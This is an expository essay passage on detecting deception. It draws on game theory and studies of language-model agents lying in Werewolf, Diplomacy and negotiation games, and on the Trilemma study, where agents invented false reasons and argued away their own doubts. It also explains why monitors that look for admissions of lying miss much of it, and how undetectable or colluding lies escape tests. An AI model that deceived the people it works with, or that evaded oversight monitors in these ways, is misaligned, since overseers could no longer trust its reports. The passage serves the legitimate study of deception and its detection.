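The self-reports are also a poor guide to who was deceiving the other players. Villagers, who have no secret role to protect, called 71% of their own statements deceptive, compared with 76% for werewolves. The villagers seem to have counted caution and omissions as deception. The paper also describes its data inconsistently. Its abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of werewolves' turns, but the main text analyses only 324 statements.

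A fairer test compares how often players flagged the werewolves' statements with how often they flagged everyone else's. They flagged 60.1% of werewolves' statements, 61.8% of the Seer's, 60.5% of the Doctor's and 49.8% of villagers'. The average across all the innocent roles was about 54%. With two werewolves among eight players, a flag would raise the probability that the speaker was a werewolf from 25% to only about 27%. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games and the villagers won ten.

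Some innocent players drew suspicion because of what they couldn't say or control. The Seer's average suspicion score fell from 57% to 48.5% after it revealed what it knew. The Doctor has to guess whom the werewolves will attack, but the other players treated bad luck as a sign of guilt. The Doctor's score was 62% when its protection failed and 54% when it succeeded.

The table makes the same comparison for several of the detectors in this section, showing how often each flagged liars and everyone else, and the resulting likelihood ratio. The *WOLF* figures compare roles, while the others compare true and false messages.

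| Who was judging | Flagged when deceptive | Flagged when honest | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging other people in Diplomacy | 11% | 7% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B in Diplomacy | 54% | 45% | 1.2 |
| CTRL-D in Diplomacy | 24% | 0.1% | about 220 |
| Language models judging werewolves and innocent roles | 60% | 54% | 1.1 |

Llama and the Werewolf players caught a larger share of liars than CTRL-D did, but mainly because they accused so many speakers. Their accusations should therefore hardly change A's beliefs.

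*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) uses a smaller game in which suspecting everyone doesn't help. A mafia member kills one of two villagers, and a detective learns who the mafia member is. The three survivors then talk and vote on whom to arrest. If the detective and the mafia member accuse each other, the remaining villager's vote decides, and a random guess would be right half the time.

The study tests deceiving, detecting and disclosing separately by changing which model plays one role while a second model plays the other two. Each pairing plays 100 games. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini won 95 games when Grok 3 Mini played the other two roles, but only 59 when Mistral 7B did. The detective knew the truth in every game, so its success depended heavily on how well the villager judged and how well the mafia member lied.

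Detectives could also fail by being too cautious. In one game, a detective identified the mafia member but only warned that she was pushing hard and suggested that everyone be careful, and the group arrested the detective.

### Does lying pay?

If listeners are this bad at spotting lies, negotiators may have little reason to be honest. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 13 language models negotiated prices, job offers and a licence for an invention. GPT-5, one of the 13, also checked the transcripts for lies, with access to both sides' private instructions. It counted about 11 lies per 100 messages from Grok 4 and 40 from Gemini 3 Pro.

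Many models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23 to 50 lies per 100 messages, and o4-mini's from 6 to 47. The researchers suggest that haggling over price encourages models to make up claims about costs and rival offers that the other side can't check. But Gemini 3 Pro's rate halved, so the explanation doesn't fit every model.

Even with the private instructions, identifying lies was difficult. When eight models judged the same transcripts, their agreement was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the eight, GPT-5's counts correlated most closely with the average of two human annotators, at 0.755.

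Negotiators who lied more than the other side tended to get slightly better deals. Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 agreements on job offers and licences in which both sides gained, comparing each side's share of the total gains with the difference in how often the two sides lied. A one-standard-deviation increase in that difference, about 58 lies per 100 messages, was associated with an extra 1.9 percentage points of the gains. This doesn't prove that the lies caused the better deals, and the analysis leaves out any negotiations that failed because of a lie.

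A bad reputation didn't appear to hurt the negotiators either. Agents whose reputation score was one standard deviation lower relative to their opponent's got 1.8 points more of the gains. But the score came from a language model that read a single transcript and judged whether the agent would be suitable for repeat business. No later partner saw the score, so the agents had no future business to lose.

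In a repeated relationship, lying for a gain this small would be easy to deter. Suppose two agents normally split the gains from each deal equally, and one can get an extra 1.9% of the total by lying. With a discount factor of 0.9, that agent's half of all future deals is worth 4.5 times the total gains from one deal. By the condition for occasional checks, lying isn't worthwhile if the chance of being exposed and losing the partner is more than about 0.4%.

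That calculation assumes that honest agents keep their partners. If A used a detector with Llama's error rates and left after the first flag, an honest partner would get through six messages without being flagged only about 3% of the time, so it would have almost no future business to protect by telling the truth.

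## When does a consistent false justification escape detection?

CTRL-D missed three-quarters of the lies in its test, and a better detector could presumably find more of them. But no detector can catch a liar that leaves others with the same evidence an honest agent would have left. The closer a liar comes to doing this, the less accurate even the best detector can be.

### The limit on every test

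Let x stand for everything A can observe over the whole relationship, including deliveries, messages, logs and other customers' reports. H(x) is the probability of the record x if B is honest, and D(x) is its probability if B follows a particular dishonest plan. A test is a rule that gives each record a probability φ(x), between 0 and 1, of leading to an accusation. Its false alarm rate is the sum of φ(x)H(x) over all records, and its detection power is the sum of φ(x)D(x), so

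power − false alarm rate = Σ φ(x) × (D(x) − H(x)).

This sum is largest if A always accuses B after records that are more likely under the dishonest plan and never after any others. It then equals the sum of the positive differences, which statisticians call the *total variation distance* between H and D, or TV(H, D). Therefore, for any test,

power ≤ false alarm rate + TV(H, D).

The distance is 0 if every record is equally likely from an honest agent and a cheating one, and 1 if no record could come from both. In the delivery example, where an honest B claims outages in 10% of rounds and a cheating B in 20%, the distance is 0.217 after three rounds. The rule that accuses B after a single claim has 48.8% power and a 27.1% false alarm rate. The difference between these rates equals the distance, so no other rule based on those three rounds can achieve a larger difference.

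More rounds help if each one adds evidence. According to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), if one round has a distance of δ and rounds are independent, the distance over n rounds is at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2). In the delivery example, δ is 0.1, so 1,000 rounds give a distance of at least 0.98. But if H and D are identical over the whole record, the distance is zero however long the record is, and every test has detection power equal to its false alarm rate.

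Wolitzky's limit on deterrence implies that rewards and penalties don't help A in that case either. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) makes the same point about audits that service providers either pass or fail. If a provider can save money without becoming more likely to fail, no reward or deposit will make it comply, though more detailed audits may. By contrast, *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023) shows that if every deviation changes what others observe by enough, some scheme of payments makes honesty strictly the best choice.

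### Lies that are too rare to notice

A lie can be practically undetectable even when it leaves some trace. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, study how to tell whether an AI model saw some of a test's questions during training. If it saw only a few, most of its answers look the same as those of a model that saw none. Their limit on detection also applies to false excuses. Over m independent rounds,

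power ≤ false alarm rate + ½√((1 + c)ᵐ − 1),

where c is the quantity that Wolitzky calls detectability. If B adds one false claim per 100 rounds to an honest rate of 10%, c is about 0.0011. After 100 rounds, the power of any test exceeds its false alarm rate by at most 17 percentage points. The limit is the same for ten false claims in 10,000 rounds. The number of false claims that B can hide therefore grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it did with A's limits on excuses.

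Shihab and colleagues also warn that a test can find nothing either because there is nothing to find or because it has too little power. In this example, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would catch B at most 22% of the time, so passing it would be only weak evidence that B is honest.

If A doesn't know B's honest outage rate, B can also hide cheating by looking like an honest supplier with worse equipment. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes the same problem with essays, since honest students write differently from one another and the detector has no information about how each of them writes.

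Even cheats that look very different from honest suppliers can be hard to catch with a single test. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) gives a mathematical example that carries over easily to outages. Suppose real outages are equally likely in the morning and the afternoon, one kind of cheat claims only morning outages, and another claims only afternoon ones. After one claim, a test with a 5% false alarm rate can flag morning claims more often only by flagging afternoon claims less often, so its power against at least one of the cheats is no more than 5%. With several claims, A can look for a suspicious run of morning or afternoon outages.

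### The right frequency in the wrong rounds

Suppose A has agreed to pay B a surcharge in rounds when B's costs are high, which happens at random half the time. B also needs extra cash in a random half of the rounds, unrelated to its costs, and claims high costs in exactly those rounds. Half of its claims are false. But A sees neither B's costs nor its need for cash, and B's claims have the same frequency and irregular pattern as an honest supplier's, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of claims is zero.

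A might detect the deception if it could see why B preferred certain rounds. If B claimed high costs whenever A placed a large order, A could notice the pattern in its own order book. Otherwise, A needs a signal that depends on B's costs, such as a price index for B's main raw material. Suppose the index matches an honest supplier's claims 80% of the time, but matches claims unrelated to costs only 50% of the time. A can count how often the index matches B's claims and accuse B if there are too few matches.

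| Rounds | A accuses B if the index matches its claims in at most | False alarm rate | Detection power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 rounds | 3.3% | 62.3% |
| 20 | 12 rounds | 3.2% | 86.8% |
| 50 | 32 rounds | 0.6% | 98.4% |

A sequential test would need about 21 rounds on average before the record was 100 times as likely if B was lying as if B was honest. If B ignored its costs in only one round out of ten and was honest in the others, the index would match 77% of its claims, and the test would need about 1,700 rounds.

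### Which policies survive undetectable deviations

In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu ask when a sender would keep to an announced policy if others could check only how often it sent each message. The policy specifies which messages the sender will use in each state of the world. The sender can secretly switch to any other policy with the same message frequencies. The announced policy is *credible* if no such switch would benefit the sender, given how the receiver responds to each message.

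In one of their examples, a dealer sells used cars at a fixed price. Of every 100 cars, 30 are good and 70 are bad. A buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 on a bad one, so he buys only if the car is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer earns 2 from any sale. An unsold car is worth 1 to the dealer if it is good and nothing if it is bad.

The dealer would like to promise to pass all 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones, and to fail the other 40. A car that passes is then just likely enough to be good for buyers to buy it, and the dealer earns 120. But once buyers trust the grades, the dealer can pass 60 bad cars instead and keep the good ones. It still passes 60 cars and fails 40, but earns 150. Buyers who foresee this won't buy, which leaves the dealer with 30 good cars and a payoff of 30. Lin and Liu show that no informative grading policy is credible here, because the dealer could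 always gain by swapping a good car that passes for a bad one that fails.

The same numbers can describe a school that grades its students. Of every 100 students, 30 are strong, and employers hire only those at least 50% likely to be strong. But the school earns 2 when a strong student finds a job and 1 when a weak one does. Passing 30 strong and 30 weak students earns it 90. Passing 60 weak students instead would earn it only 60, so the policy is credible even though no employer could detect the switch.

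The general condition is *cyclical monotonicity*. Take any list of states θ₁, …, θₙ and the receiver's actions a₁, …, aₙ that go with them under the policy. If u is the sender's payoff and aₙ₊₁ means a₁, the policy is credible exactly when every such list satisfies

u(θ₁, a₁) + … + u(θₙ, aₙ) ≥ u(θ₁, a₂) + … + u(θₙ, aₙ₊₁).

Under this condition, the sender can't gain by reassigning the receiver's actions among the states. It fails for the dealer, who gets 2 + 0 from selling a good car and keeping a bad one, but 1 + 2 from doing the reverse. It holds for the school, where the two sums are 2 and 1.

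By the same comparison, A's quota on excuses keeps B honest only if the extra cost to B of replacement goods is at least what B would gain by selling a delivery elsewhere. If the sender's preference for one action over another is the same in every state, every policy is credible, but only because the sender is indifferent between honesty and the alternatives. Even a small advantage from claiming in one round rather than another would end that indifference.

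These results depend on the receiver never learning the true state. In a repeated relationship, buyers would soon discover that none of the cars the dealer passed were good. The used-car problem is therefore a better model for excuses that nobody can check than for goods that customers take home. Lin and Liu also assume very large numbers of cars or students, although they show that their results hold approximately for large finite samples.

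### When several agents tell the same false story

A lie can go undetected because no single listener has enough evidence against it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the auctioneer falsely reports a second-highest bid just below the winner's own, the winner can't tell, although the losing bidders could expose the lie by comparing their bids with the reported one. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call an auction credible if the auctioneer has no reason to cheat in ways that no single bidder would detect. Among the one-shot auctions they consider, only the first-price auction is credible, because the winner pays its own bid and can check the price.

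Comparing firms' reports doesn't help detect deception if the deceptive firms have coordinated what they say. Earlier, a third firm's sales reports helped identify which of three firms was choosing its reports by coin toss. Suppose instead that firm A reports honestly, while firms B and C invent their reports together and make them agree 85.6% of the time, as two honest firms' reports would. A's reports match each of theirs only half the time, because theirs are unrelated to sales. The record then has exactly the same distribution as if B and C were honest and A were tossing a coin. A listener who accuses whichever firm disagrees with the other two would accuse A, the only honest firm, in 42.8% of rounds.

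Adding more witnesses from the same group wouldn't help. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a similar result about automated monitors of financial systems. If the monitors all have the same blind spot, adding more of them doesn't reveal what they miss.

Conspirators can still give themselves away by agreeing too often. Two honest witnesses who each make mistakes 5% of the time, independently, agree in 90.5% of rounds. After 47 rounds of unbroken agreement, the record is about 100 times as likely if the witnesses prepared a story as if they are honest. To avoid detection, conspirators have to stage disagreements about as often as honest witnesses would disagree, anticipate questions about details, and hope that no outsider has independent evidence.

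B may silence a witness instead of recruiting it. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an informed monitor, C, whom the agent under investigation, B, can threaten. If A acts only when C complains, B can infer from A's actions that C has complained, which makes the threat more effective. C's silence may then mean that B is honest or that C is afraid.

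### Reasons that exist only in the speaker's mind

B can avoid most of these checks by justifying itself with a claim about its intentions. "I held the goods back because I thought you'd prefer a fresher batch" contradicts no equipment log or other customer's report. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) uses a formal version of this idea in a model where someone acts on a secret message while an outsider watches. Her action is deniable if some preference she might plausibly have would explain it without the message. An action is therefore weaker evidence of a secret message when the outsider considers more preferences possible.

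A statement about intentions is easier to test if B has to stand by it. If B cares about freshness, it should also hold back old goods in rounds when it has no other buyer. A can also tell B that it doesn't mind older stock. If B still won't deliver, freshness probably wasn't the reason. But B can invent a new motive each time, and honest agents sometimes have several reasons or don't know which one mattered most.

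### Agents whose real reason is confidential

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) gave AI agents a reason they could not reveal and then pressed them to explain themselves. In a simulated company, four employees have their agents divide two tasks on Slack. Alice and Carol are both data scientists, and one of them has to work with Bob. Each has said in private messages that she won't, because of repeated harassment. Their agents can read these messages but have instructions not to reveal anything private. Another agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking for "the actual obstacle".

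An agent in this position can reveal the real reason, refuse to explain, give in, or offer a different reason. The researchers could check some of these substitute reasons because each woman had also written privately that she was badly prepared for the task without Bob, so an agent that called her well suited to it was contradicting something it had read.

The main experiment involved 140 agents running on seven open-weight models, and 135 of them tried to avoid Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, usually about skills or schedules, and another 66 misdirected the others by citing something true that wasn't their real reason. In total, 107 of the 135 (79%) gave a false or misleading reason, though nobody had told them to deceive. Most of the other 28 declined to explain.

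Only eight of the 41 agents that made false claims invented something outright. Most started from something true, such as a real past project, and drew a conclusion that other evidence contradicted. A colleague would not have caught the false conclusion by checking that the project existed.

Confidentiality instructions seem to have encouraged deception. Without one, 71% of agents revealed that the problem was Bob and 21% made false claims. With the standard instruction, 29% revealed it and 29% made false claims. With a stricter instruction, 1% revealed it and 28% made false claims.

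In a second experiment, agents could use an excuse that was literally true. George, a colleague, asked Alice for an hour at 4 pm, the only time Bob was free to meet. In 28 of 70 runs, including eight of GPT-5.6 Sol's ten, Alice's agent explicitly gave the clash as a reason for not taking the task with Bob. Checking Alice's calendar would have confirmed the appointment. But when the researchers removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob, agents usually offered to move George's meeting.

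A colleague would see only one of these conditions and couldn't make that comparison, but offering to remove the obstacle sometimes exposed the false excuse. When Bob proposed a later time, GPT-5.6 Sol still refused the task and then denied that scheduling was the issue, contradicting its earlier excuse.

### Arguing the doubt away

The researchers could also read the reasoning that the open-weight models wrote before posting. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false or that they couldn't verify it. But 18 of them then argued the doubt away, for example by calling the claim a more positive description of the same facts. Twelve ended up treating the claim itself as true, while the other six settled on a different statement that was true and left the original doubt unanswered.

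The remaining 21 agents never acknowledged a problem, although each had read the fact that contradicted its claim. All 66 misdirecting agents acknowledged giving a substitute reason, but this is true by definition, because the study counted an agent as misdirecting only if its reasoning showed it.

The researchers then added an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf. They compared 100 agents with this instruction to 100 without it. Both groups used five models and the strict confidentiality rule.

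| | Without the honesty instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Made a false claim | 30 | 28 |
| … after acknowledging the problem in their reasoning | 21 | 12 |
| Misdirected | 34 | 38 |
| Did not deceive | 23 | 26 |

The instruction barely changed how often agents made false claims, but 43% fewer agents acknowledged the problem first. Taraz and colleagues suggest that it led agents to skip the doubt instead of being honest. This is plausible because the agents still had a preference to protect, a secret to keep and a chair demanding reasons. They could have declined to answer, but they could also satisfy the instruction, at least in their own reasoning, by not calling the claim a lie. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because the numbers are small and the two agents in each run influenced each other.

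A monitor that searched for admissions of falsehood would have caught 70% of the agents that made false claims without the instruction and 43% of those that made them with it. Its operator might have concluded that the instruction had nearly halved lying. A monitor that required the agent to still consider the claim false when posting it would have done far worse, because only one of the 41 agents in the main experiment clearly still thought so, and one more never settled its doubt. The models in Shi and colleagues' single-round games also broke promises without mentioning the breach in their reasoning.

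Methods that look for awareness of lying inside a model could have the same weakness. If a model represents its false claim as true, a probe trained on knowingly false statements may not flag the claim. *Trilemma* didn't test this, and written reasoning may not show what a model represents internally. But lies in Sobel's sense don't depend on awareness. *Trilemma* used a language model to identify false claims by comparing each message with what the agent had read, without seeing the agent's reasoning, and humans reviewed the findings. The other employees' agents couldn't have made this comparison because they had no access to the private messages.

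All of these results come from a single scenario, and some models showed signs of suspecting a test. Taraz and colleagues therefore don't treat the rates as estimates of how often the models deceive in general.

### What staying undetectable costs the deceiver

B can escape every test only by giving up some of the freedom that made lying worthwhile. Suppose B learns about the price index and can see it before claiming high costs. B can restore the honest match rate of 80% by making the claim in 80% of the rounds when the index is high and 20% of those when it is low. Within those limits, it gives priority to rounds when it needs cash. B now gets the surcharge in 70% of the rounds when it needs cash, compared with 100% before A used the index and 50% for an honest supplier. B has lost three-fifths of its advantage, even though A has not exposed a lie. If the index matched B's true costs perfectly,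 B could avoid detection only by telling the truth.

An undetectable deviation also needn't be profitable or harmful. The school could switch to passing weak students without anyone noticing, but had no reason to. Being able to cheat made the dealer worse off, because buyers who knew about it stopped buying. Rahman's 2010 draft on monitoring the monitor gives another reason not to worry about every undetectable deviation. If a monitor can replace its assigned checks with something statistically indistinguishable from them whatever the workers do, the replacement must reveal the workers' cheating just as well. For instance, A might not care whether C inspects B's equipment in the order it promised.

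In *Trilemma*, the agents' false reasons protected women avoiding someone who had harassed them, but also misled colleagues about the women's skills and left a task unstaffed. The false reasons rarely got the agents what they wanted. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed, mostly because neither agent would give in.

When an undetectable lie is both profitable and harmful, A has to change the deal instead of the test. If A pays B a surcharge of 10 whenever B claims high costs, it could instead pay 5 extra in every round. The average price would be the same, and B would gain nothing by choosing when to claim high costs. But an honest B would then have to cover its own costs in expensive rounds, so it might ask for a higher price.
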